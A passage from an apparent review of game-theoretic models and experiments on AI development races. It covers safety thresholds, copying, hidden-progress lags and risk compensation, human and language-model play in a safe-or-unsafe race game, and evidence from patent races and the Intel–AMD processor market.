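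In the long race, though, copying makes a difference only when p is between 50 and about 58 percent. Below that range, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, so the threat of being copied gives neither a reason to be safe. Above it, a team prefers safety even against a rival that would never retaliate. In the short race, a team facing a safe rival does better by being unsafe until p reaches about 67 percent, whether or not the rival copies.

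Punishing unsafe work has a similar limit. In Han and colleagues' model, inspectors may catch an unsafe team in any round, and the team then loses that round's earnings. If the chance of being caught is one half, the danger needed to make safety the best response to a safe team falls from 58 to 17 percent in the long race. It hardly changes in the short race, because a caught team still collects the prize.

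### How far to trust the copying result

The result for the long race depends on which strategies are allowed. Suppose a team is safe until it has three steps left and then turns unsafe. It finishes in two rounds, while a copier needs three, so it wins 10,000 instead of 5,000. It has practically no risk of disaster, since it was unsafe in only two rounds out of almost a million. Copying can't prevent this, because the copier turns unsafe too late to catch up. If teams could choose this strategy, two copiers would no longer be in equilibrium.

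The formulas also overstate the payoff of copiers who face an unsafe rival. Such a copier is itself unsafe in every round but the first, yet its payoff includes no risk of disaster. This doesn't affect the comparison above, which concerns the unsafe team's payoff, but it does affect the paper's simulations of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever earns more. In a long race without inspections, the formulas favour copying over unsafe play once p passes 25 percent. If copiers bore the same risk as their rivals, the threshold would be 50 percent. That removes part of the paper's case for encouraging risk-taking in long races, which rests on the claim that teams would otherwise be too careful.

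In short races, imitation also raises the threshold for safe play, which is more likely than unsafe play to take over the population only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. The threshold rises to 88 percent with three teams in each race and 94 percent with five, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. The 67 percent threshold is more relevant to two AI developers, because they are not a population of imitators.

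### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total distance it has travelled. The race has no finishing line, so neither firm can gain from a last-minute sprint.

A safety threshold marks how much capability existing safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. (In the discussion of *Racing to Ruin*, g stood for the growth of profit.) While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster that ends all profits for both firms has a hazard rate of λ. The hazard rate can rise with the distance above the threshold, but the example below keeps it constant.

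A firm's profit grows at rate α times its own speed and shrinks at rate β times its rival's speed. The firm discounts the future at rate r, so a profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate γ is worth 1/(r + λ − γ), where λ is zero if the firms stay within the threshold.

This example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, and the firms start level and exactly at the threshold. A firm that paces moves at speed 0.5, the same speed as safety, and a firm that races moves at speed 1. The table shows the value of one firm's profits, as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time, if both firms keep the same speed forever.

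| Firm and its rival | Growth of profit | Hazard rate | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Firm races, rival paces | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.417 |
| Firm paces, rival races | 0 | 0.9 | 0.256 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.9 | 0.345 |

Each firm can see the other's speed and respond at once. If A starts racing, B races too, so A gets 0.345 rather than the 0.417 it would get if B kept pacing. A gets 0.400 when both pace, so it has no reason to start racing. If the firms had to choose a speed once, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would be better for each firm whatever its rival did. Being able to respond makes it closer to a coordination game.

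### The two cutoffs

Whether pacing can last depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. If both firms speed up from g to 1, each firm's profit grows faster by

(1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.5 in the example. If only one firm speeds up, its profit grows faster by

(1 − g)α,

which is 1.0. The difference between the two is the damage that the rival's extra speed does.

When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more if they race than if they pace. A firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by going at full speed, because its rival can't go any faster, so no promise or threat can make it accept less. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing is then an equilibrium and that permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold is not.

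When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing.

When the hazard is above 1.0, speeding up alone doesn't benefit a firm, even if the rival never responds. Pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing from every position is no longer one. These results concern Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on how the firms got there.

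Firms that remember the past can use a simpler strategy in the middle range. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever if either has ever raced. The threat is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a wide class of profit functions, this strategy can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing forever is worth at least as much to both firms as racing at every level of capability.

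Cooperation between the firms need not mean safety, though. If they are patient enough that r + λ < α, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the threshold, which earns both of them more than pacing would.

### Why one firm can't slow down alone

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would gain if they moved from racing to pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. The danger depends only on the more capable system. If A slows down while B keeps racing, B's system still passes the threshold, so A faces the same hazard and also falls behind. A's payoff falls from 0.345 to 0.256.

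A firm with a small lead has more influence. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is at the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces, neither firm is in danger until the follower catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. The value of this safe period depends on what the follower does next.

| Leader's choice | Follower's behaviour after catching up | Value to the leader |
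| --- | --- | --- |
| Race from the start | It never catches up | 0.345 |
| Pace until the firms are level | It keeps racing, so the leader resumes racing | 0.340 |
| Pace until the firms are level | It paces too | 0.370 |

The leader loses very little if it waits and the follower races anyway. By these figures, the leader should wait if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will then pace. In the racing equilibrium, it puts that chance at zero. The firms' expectations of each other therefore keep them racing, and a credible announcement could change those expectations, as in the simple coordination game.

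This also explains why the upper cutoff doesn't guarantee restraint. Above it, a leader would rather pace for a while than race, which rules out racing from every position. Two firms that are exactly level can't do this, because neither can hold back the more capable system on its own. Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date. The bound applies to every subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it requires safety to advance at more than half of full speed and r to exceed α.

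### When the rival finds out late

So far each firm has seen the other's speed immediately. In another version of the model, a firm deploys its work a fixed time L after doing it, and the work stays hidden until then. Only deployed systems earn profits or create danger. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore keep its lead for a time L before its rival's response reaches the market.

During that time, the firm's profit grows at 2 from its own progress and shrinks at 0.5 from its rival's, for a net rate of 1.5. Once the rival's response arrives, growth falls to 1. With r = 3 and λ = 0.9, secret racing is worth

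B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term covers the period before the response and the second covers everything after it. With no lag, B(L) is 0.345, the value of racing against a rival that responds at once. As the lag grows, B(L) rises towards 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.400, and B(L) reaches that value when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L = 0.61. If the lag is any longer, each firm gains by cheating and pacing can't last.

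The unit of time is arbitrary, so 0.61 doesn't translate into months. In that time, a cheating firm can raise its profit 84 percent above what it would have earned by pacing, while running a 42 percent chance of disaster. The table shows how the longest tolerable lag changes with the hazard.

| Hazard rate | Value of pacing | Value of both racing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
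| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example to an evaluator inside the company. In this model, racing by both firms is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. But a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news can break an agreement to stop, because stopping is irreversible and each firm fears that the other may never stop.

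### Why more danger can help

A higher hazard lowers the value of racing but doesn't change the value of pacing, because firms that stay within the threshold never face the hazard. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore gives each firm more to lose by starting a race, so the agreement can survive a lag almost seven times as long.

In the middle range, more danger makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only firms that pace benefit. If both firms race, the chance of disaster within one unit of time rises from 45 percent at a hazard of 0.6 to 59 percent at 0.9.

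Danger has no such benefit for two evenly matched teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that cuts safety even slightly more than its rival wins the whole prize, and the rival can't respond. In the model discussed here, a slight lead brings only slightly more profit, and the rival can respond by racing too. Two equal developers are therefore in much less danger if the rewards arrive gradually and each can watch the other.

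### When the firms have already gone too far

The example started with both firms exactly at the threshold. If they start above it, they first have to pause until safety catches up. The danger continues during the pause because their existing systems are still more capable than safety research can handle. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger ended as soon as both firms stopped.

When two firms are level and the hazard is 0.9, pausing together is worth more than racing only if safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Two firms that race from the threshold get that far ahead of safety in 0.12 units. After that, they would rather race forever than pause, even if each were sure that the other would pause too. If the firms were more patient, with a discount rate of 1.2 instead of 3, they would wait up to 0.38 units.

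Both firms also have to know where the threshold is. If they overestimated it, they could pass the point of no return while believing they were still pacing. The model leaves this problem out by assuming that both firms always observe the threshold exactly.

### What the result depends on

In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can be an equilibrium as long as g is at least 0.1. If safety research needed access to the newest systems, slowing capability might also slow safety, and g could fall below 0.1. Both firms also share one threshold, so each would benefit from its rival's safety research and might prefer to let the rival pay for it.

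Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. It doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g is to 1. In that case, firms that race move away from safety so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

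The assumption that a disaster ends all profits matters even more. Suppose instead that each disaster permanently halved both firms' profits, and that the firms could continue operating and have further disasters. A hazard of 0.9 would then affect their decisions as much as a hazard of 0.45 does in the original model. Because 0.45 is below the lower cutoff, pacing would fail. The model therefore supports voluntary restraint only against accidents that would ruin the firms. If most of the harm would fall on other people, the firms could find it profitable to race when society would want them to pace.

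When Han and colleagues let one team's disaster also hurt its safe rival, their results for short races hardly changed. A safe team with an unsafe rival would lose the prize anyway, so a disaster takes little from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that is pacing has a valuable future to lose.

The model also includes no drawback to racing except the danger. If firms needed more chips and data centres to go faster, as AI developers do, they would gain less from racing, and pacing would be easier to sustain.

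Both cutoffs would stay the same with three firms if a firm's two rivals together reduced its profit at rate β. In practice, a third firm is one more developer to watch, and it might refuse to pace. If it refuses while level with the others, it takes the most capable system past the threshold, and the other two gain no safety by holding back. A firm that is well behind can race without adding to the danger until it reaches the threshold. Two leading developers could therefore pace even with several smaller rivals, but only until one of those rivals caught up.

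### When better safety leads to more risk

A faster-moving threshold helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate, but progress in safety can also backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes this second model as combining a nuclear arms race with a patent race.

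Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. At the top level it can deploy the technology without risk. Below that level, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning the race but is more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, so e again measures enmity.

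In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. Suppose each attempt to deploy the most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. In the safest equilibrium, both states wait and deploy a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. By the model's rules, the race then ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If safety research cuts the risk of each attempt to 15 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 16 percent.

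Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation. It occurs only when the states are holding back because of the danger. If they are already deploying their most powerful versions, which is more likely when enmity is high, any further improvement in safety reduces the overall risk.

The same effect appears in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. When the hazard above the threshold is 0.9, two firms that pace face no danger. If systems above the threshold became safer and the hazard fell to 0.4, racing would become more profitable than pacing, and the firms would face a 33 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. Research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold can therefore tempt firms to exceed it. Raising the threshold instead lets them go faster without added risk.

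### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a level race can be safer than one with a laggard when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it some chance of winning. A laggard that expects to lose may take a large risk for a small chance of victory. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better, with less danger.

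The effect can be large. Suppose enmity is 0.95, so that losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and knowledge advances only about once in 100 periods. Each attempt by the laggard then has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 3.5 percent chance of winning. A state that has caught up can deploy equally powerful technology with a 1 percent chance of disaster. Under the model's rules, the race ends in disaster about 39 percent of the time if one state starts a level of knowledge behind, and about 7 percent of the time if both start at the higher level.

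At lower enmity the comparison reverses, because the lagging state prefers to wait until it has caught up. When enmity is very low, neither state deploys the technology until it is safe, so both kinds of race are free of risk.

This is very different from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a known tie is the worst case. In the draft, the states can wait, and two level states each have a fair chance of being the first to master a safe version. Both of the draft's main results also hold with more than two states. However, the draft conjectures that extra rivals would make a close race more dangerous, because each state would have less hope of winning by waiting.

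## Experiments with people and language models

Two recent experiments put people and language models in an AI race where they risk losing everything. Older experiments use research races without this risk to test whether rivals invest the most when they are level.

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the repeated game by Han and colleagues. Domingos and Han recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each played a single race against an anonymous opponent. Both players took the role of a company seeking "technological supremacy" and started level. In every round, they chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's past choices, progress and risk.

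As in Han and colleagues' game, an unsafe move took a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds and players could not plan a final sprint. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tied.

Unsafe moves could lead to a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only the winner could suffer a setback, or both players if they tied. Each unit was worth two pence, so the prize was £2. Players also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work.

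Suppose first that a player can only be safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The table shows average earnings in units.

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe against safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

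Let p be the maximum risk. Against a safe rival, a player earns 59 by playing safe and 121.6(1 − p) by playing unsafe, so safe play is better when p is above about 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, a player earns 5.4 by playing safe and 68(1 − p) by playing unsafe, so safe play is better only when p is above about 0.921. Mutual unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium below 0.515, and mutual safe play is the only one above 0.921. Between the two thresholds, both are equilibria, which makes the game a coordination game.

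Domingos and Han's groups at 60 and 90 percent are both in this middle range, but the payoffs favour safety much more strongly at 90 percent. At 60 percent, a player should choose safety only if the rival is at least 68 percent likely to do the same. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough. If people responded to these payoffs, the 90 percent group should have been far safer.

### What people did

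Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk was higher. From the second round on, they made unsafe moves 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. The effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages relative to the spread among individuals, was −0.03, or practically zero. Domingos and Han had registered in advance their prediction that the higher risk would make people safer.

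The group at 10 percent acted unsafely 64.0 percent of the time. Its difference from the other two groups has a small to moderate effect size of about one third. The difference is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it is not significant in a regression that adjusts for the players' characteristics. Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group at 60 percent. This is weak evidence that people took more risk when the danger was slight.

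The players were also far from either equilibrium in the table, because most of them mixed safe and unsafe moves. Mixing moves can make sense, because a player who can change course has better options than being safe or unsafe throughout. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the race outright. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who makes that one move has a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie gives each player a strong reason to cut safety slightly.

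Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With all four strategies, they find that the equilibria at 10 and 60 percent consist of always being unsafe or of starting unsafe and copying. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is starting safe and copying. That last result depends on limiting players to these four strategies. Against a rival who starts safe and copies, a player could earn 61.3 units on average instead of 59 by staying safe until the fifth round, making one unsafe move and then returning to safety.

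The lack of any difference between 60 and 90 percent risk is even more surprising given the four-strategy model's results. When members of a simulated population tend to imitate high earners, the rate of unsafe play is 99.2 percent at the lowest risk, 98.0 percent at the middle one and 1.9 percent at the highest. Domingos and Han get much closer to the human pattern by making imitation almost random. In their best-fitting version, a player who sees someone else earning 50 units more has a 62 percent chance of switching to that person's strategy, compared with 50 percent under pure chance. The fit of such a noisy model is weak evidence that people were responding to the payoffs.

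### When one player gets ahead

The paper's title comes from a further analysis that Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. They used 2,888 choices from the second round onwards to estimate how a player's next move depends on the gap between the two players and the last move each made.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to match their rivals. When a player had just made a safe move, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with 83 percent higher odds that the player's next move would be unsafe, equivalent to a rise from a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Some of this may come from differences between pairs, since two players who both like risk will appear to copy each other. In the mixed-effects model that Domingos and Han had registered, which allows each pair its own general level of risk, the increase in the odds falls to about 33 percent and is no longer significant at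 the 5 percent level.

The effect of falling behind is less certain. The table converts Domingos and Han's estimates into the change in the odds of an unsafe move for each additional step a player is ahead.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

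After a round in which both players were safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, as the title suggests. But this result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in the version that leaves out each player's first move. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. When Domingos and Han fit one average effect for all situations, leaders are slightly more unsafe than followers, but the difference isn't significant at the 5 percent level.

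Followers may also have a simpler reason to be unsafe than the fear of falling behind. Under the rules, only a winner can suffer a setback, so a follower who never catches up earns more in every round by being unsafe and risks nothing, while an unsafe leader risks the prize. Real AI development may not reward followers for haste in this way, since a developer in second place can also cause an accident.

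The analysis doesn't show whether level players take the most risk. It fits a straight line across the gap between players, from far behind to far ahead, so it would miss a peak in the middle. The players' general attitude to risk didn't explain much either. Before the race, each player chose among six gambles of increasing risk, and those who picked the riskier ones were no more likely to be unsafe.

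### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game: two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. The table shows how often the OpenAI and Google models were unsafe at each maximum risk, next to the human rates from the second round onwards.

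| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

The Google models became safer as the risk rose. People became only slightly safer, and the OpenAI models did not become safer at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision when the risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Its average of 33 percent unsafe decisions over the first five rounds implies that it was also nearly always safe when the risk was 60 percent. Of the seven models, it came closest to the equilibria of the two-strategy game, and it settled on the safe equilibrium wherever there were two. Claude Sonnet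 5 averaged 22 percent unsafe decisions.

A language model can have nearly the same average as people and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano made the unsafe choice 54 percent of the time over the first five rounds, compared with 56 percent for people. Pham and colleagues then trained a statistical model on each group's choices to see which facts best predicted the next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

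Each model's play also varied much less than the human sample's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The human sample included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Running one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for testing many different people.

Language models are a poor substitute for asking executives, because a model told to represent a cautious or reckless executive mostly plays as the prompt describes. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they represented had one of six levels of appetite for risk. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

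A model may also misunderstand the game it is playing. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those about the current state of a race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. When the researchers presented the same game with different stories, its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33 percent. The larger models may well do better, but we can't tell from their rates of unsafe play alone whether they were weighing the danger or reacting to the wording.

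Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's rate is much higher than it was with two players, but adding a third player may not have caused the increase, because the longer prompt and the different payoffs could also have had an effect. Under the paper's formula, a round in which everybody is safe gives each player 1 when there are two players, 0 when there are four and −0.2 when there are five, so safe development becomes less rewarding for a reason that has little to do with racing.

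### Do level rivals invest the most?

Laboratory experiments on research races leave out danger, so they test only speed. The evidence that tied players invest the most is fairly good for races where progress is certain and weaker for races where it depends on luck.

In the working paper *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a race much like Fudenberg and colleagues' race in which a firm takes one step or two. The main addition was that if both players invested, each gained an extra step from the other's research. In equilibrium, players still spend the most when they are level, and a player two or more steps behind still gives up.

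People played roughly this way. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. As predicted, races with a level start wasted more of the players' money than races with an unequal start, but the unequal races also wasted some, when the prediction was none. Players invested more after a round in which they had gained from each other's research. They may have been responding to the gain itself or to a rival who was still investing, since the gain occurred only when both had invested.

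An earlier test with uncertain progress, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002), was less favourable. It used the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, in which leaders invest more than followers and both invest less as the gap widens. Tied players did invest more as they neared the end, but investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the tie may not have been the cause. Leaders invested no more than followers who were still within reach, and a wider gap didn't make the race more like a monopoly.

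Kassab and Xie's subjects played ten races each, and their choices moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the session. Either practice or the certainty of progress could explain why the theory predicted choices better in this experiment than in the other.

In theory, small changes in the parameters of a race with no finish determine whether the firms keep competing or one takes a permanent lead. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, found that people responded much less to those changes than the theory predicts, and that in most versions of the game one player tended to end up with an entrenched lead. The theory fits the results better if it assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

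### Why being level makes firms hurry

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how much two firms earn when neither is ahead. In one version they split the full market profit, in another they split half of it, and in a third, called full competition, they earn nothing, as if a price war had used up their margins. Every version has two firms, and if one is ahead, it gets the whole profit and the other gets nothing.

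The theory behind the experiment has a simple form. Let π be a leader's profit, r the discount rate and Δ the share of π that a level firm gains by moving ahead, which runs from one half to 1. If research at rate z costs z²/2, and a firm that is behind can't catch up by copying for free, a level firm chooses

z = −r + √(r² + 2Δπ).

Research therefore rises with Δ. A firm that is behind has the opposite incentive, because catching up is less profitable when level firms earn little. But catching up also gives it a chance to take the lead later, which matters more to a patient firm. The table shows the model's solution for π = 1.

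| | Level firms split the full profit | Level firms earn nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level firm, r = 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Firm behind, r = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Level firm, r = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Firm behind, r = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

In the laboratory, the game had either an 80 or a 10 percent chance of ending after each period, so some players had much more reason than others to think ahead. As predicted, stronger competition made level players invest more and players who were behind invest less, with the largest drop when the game was likely to be short. In a separate 50-period experiment, stronger competition raised total innovation and left fewer pairs level.

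Aghion and colleagues assigned the starting positions and the strength of competition themselves, so their experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing industries would be. It suggests that two equal AI developers would hurry more if customers saw their products as interchangeable and bought whichever was cheaper. If each had loyal customers and a comfortable profit margin, staying level would be less of a problem, and they would have less reason to rush to get ahead.

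Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 study by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's view that level firms can restrain themselves when no finish line is in sight.

Aghion and colleagues report that in one-period patent races that Isaac and Reynolds ran in 1988, each contestant invested less when there were more rivals, but total investment rose. The same pattern appears in Loury's model, where firms pay for their research at the start. This result doesn't support the idea that a third developer makes each of the first two hurry more, though contestants in a single period couldn't react to each other.

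### From small games to AI companies

Everyone in the AI-race experiment played against a rival, so it can't show how many of their unsafe moves came from competition and how many they would have made anyway, for instance because unsafe work paid more in each round. A comparison group of people playing alone for the same prize would have provided a baseline. Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they varied only the level of danger.

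The stakes were also small. At the maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who were always safe earned about £1.18 each, and two who were always unsafe earned about 14 pence each. With so little to lose, some people may have gambled for fun or not worked out the odds. A company facing ruin would probably study the danger more carefully, but it would also have far more to gain from winning, so higher stakes could make it either more or less cautious.

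A race of nine rounds leaves little time to build trust. Spread over the race, the prize of 100 was worth about 11 units a round, several times what a player could earn in the round itself. The experiment thus resembles the short races of Han and colleagues, where the threat of being copied does little to deter unsafe play. It is weaker evidence about a contest that lasts for years and pays its participants along the way. Each person also raced only once, without the practice that brought Kassab and Xie's subjects closer to equilibrium. AI companies can't practice the whole race either, although they can watch each other through many releases.

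The largest difference is that a setback hurt only the player who had it. Suppose instead that one disaster wiped out both players' earnings, with the same probability whether one or both had always been unsafe. A safe player facing an unsafe rival would then expect 5.4(1 − p) instead of 5.4, while two unsafe players would still expect 68(1 − p) each. The upper threshold of 0.921 would disappear, because mutual unsafe play would remain an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty. The lower threshold would stay at 0.515, so two players who trusted each other could still both play safe. People might also take more care if they could ruin someone else. An experiment with private risk can't measure that concern, or the temptation to be reckless because the rival's recklessness has already put both players in danger.

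## Observation: does rivalry make real duopolists faster?

Researchers set the prize and the rules in a laboratory race, but in a real market they have to work with whatever happened. To compare a race model with a market, they choose one of the model's predictions, find a measure of speed, and estimate how fast each firm would have moved without its rival. The last step is the hardest, because nobody can observe the same market without the rivalry.

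Comparing a firm's speed before and after a rival arrives can be misleading. The rival may have entered because a new technology had just made rapid progress possible, in which case the first firm would have sped up anyway. Innovation also affects competition, since a firm that innovates successfully can drive its rivals out. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) calls this effect the major obstacle to research on the subject. It can make competition look worse for innovation than it is, because the fastest innovators end up with the fewest rivals.

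Igami and Uetake (2015), in *Mergers, Competition, & Innovation*, point out another problem with comparisons before and after a merger. The hope of selling out to a rival later can encourage a firm to enter the market or do more research now, and a comparison that starts with the merger misses this effect.

Speed is also hard to measure, because a firm can spend more on research and still progress no faster. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) tracked both effort and results after the number of hard disk makers fell from five to three. It measured effort by research spending and patents, and results by new products and their cost to users.

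Researchers can't observe the same industry both with and without rivalry, so they estimate rivalry's effect on innovation in two main ways. They can build a model of an industry, fit it to the data and solve it again without the rival. Or they can look for changes in competition caused by something unrelated to innovation, such as a new trade agreement.

### Intel and AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models the market for PC processors, where Intel and AMD made 95 percent of sales. Its data cover the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004. Benchmark tests make chip speed easy to measure, and performance doubled about every seven quarters.

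The two firms were fairly close in technology but unequal in other ways. Intel's chips were at least as good as AMD's in 83 percent of quarters, AMD's research budget was about a quarter of Intel's, and buyers would pay an estimated $194 more for the Intel brand. AMD could keep up partly because the firms licensed their technology to each other. Each firm released new products nearly every quarter and earned money from them, rather than racing for a single prize.

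In the model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Its research either fails or makes its chip 20 percent faster, and a bigger budget raises the chance of success. A firm one step behind needs only about a quarter of the budget it would need in the lead for the same chance of success. Buyers then decide whether to buy a new chip or keep the one they have, taking likely future chips and prices into account.

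Goettler and Gordon set seven parameters, including how much buyers value speed, to make simulated markets match 15 features of the data, such as average prices and rates of improvement. They then solved the model with Intel alone and with two identical Intels, the study's closest case to a race between equals. The table also includes a planner who maximises the combined benefit to firms and buyers. The doubling times in the table follow from the 20 percent steps.

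| | Chance per quarter that the best chip improves | Time for speed to double | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | 19.0 months | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | 18.3 months | $297 | $1,672 million |
| Two identical Intels | 50.1% | 22.8 months | $147 | $652 million |
| Planner | 86.9% | 13.1 months | $44 | $6,672 million |

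Without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster than the two firms did together. Two equal firms would have innovated about 20 percent more slowly than Intel alone. Patent-race models instead predict that a firm speeds up when it has an equal rival.

The main reason is that processors last. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases replaced an older machine. If Intel had no rival, it would still compete with the chips it had already sold, because their owners would buy again only for a big improvement. It could also charge them most of what the improvement was worth. A rival forces prices down, so each improvement earns less, and this effect is strongest when the rival is equal.

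Losing also does less harm here than in a patent race, where the loser gets nothing. A processor maker that falls behind loses some sales until it catches up, and copying makes catching up fairly cheap.

Buyers were still about $12 billion a year better off with AMD in the market. Without it, they would have gained from slightly faster progress but lost more from higher prices.

### When a rival would have made Intel faster

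Under other conditions, the same model predicts the opposite, that two firms would innovate faster than one. This would happen if new customers arrived fast enough, because a lone Intel would then depend less on persuading existing owners to upgrade. It would also happen if buyers cared much more about speed and less about price. If chips wore out sooner, innovation would slow down with one firm or two, but more with two, so durability alone doesn't determine which is faster.

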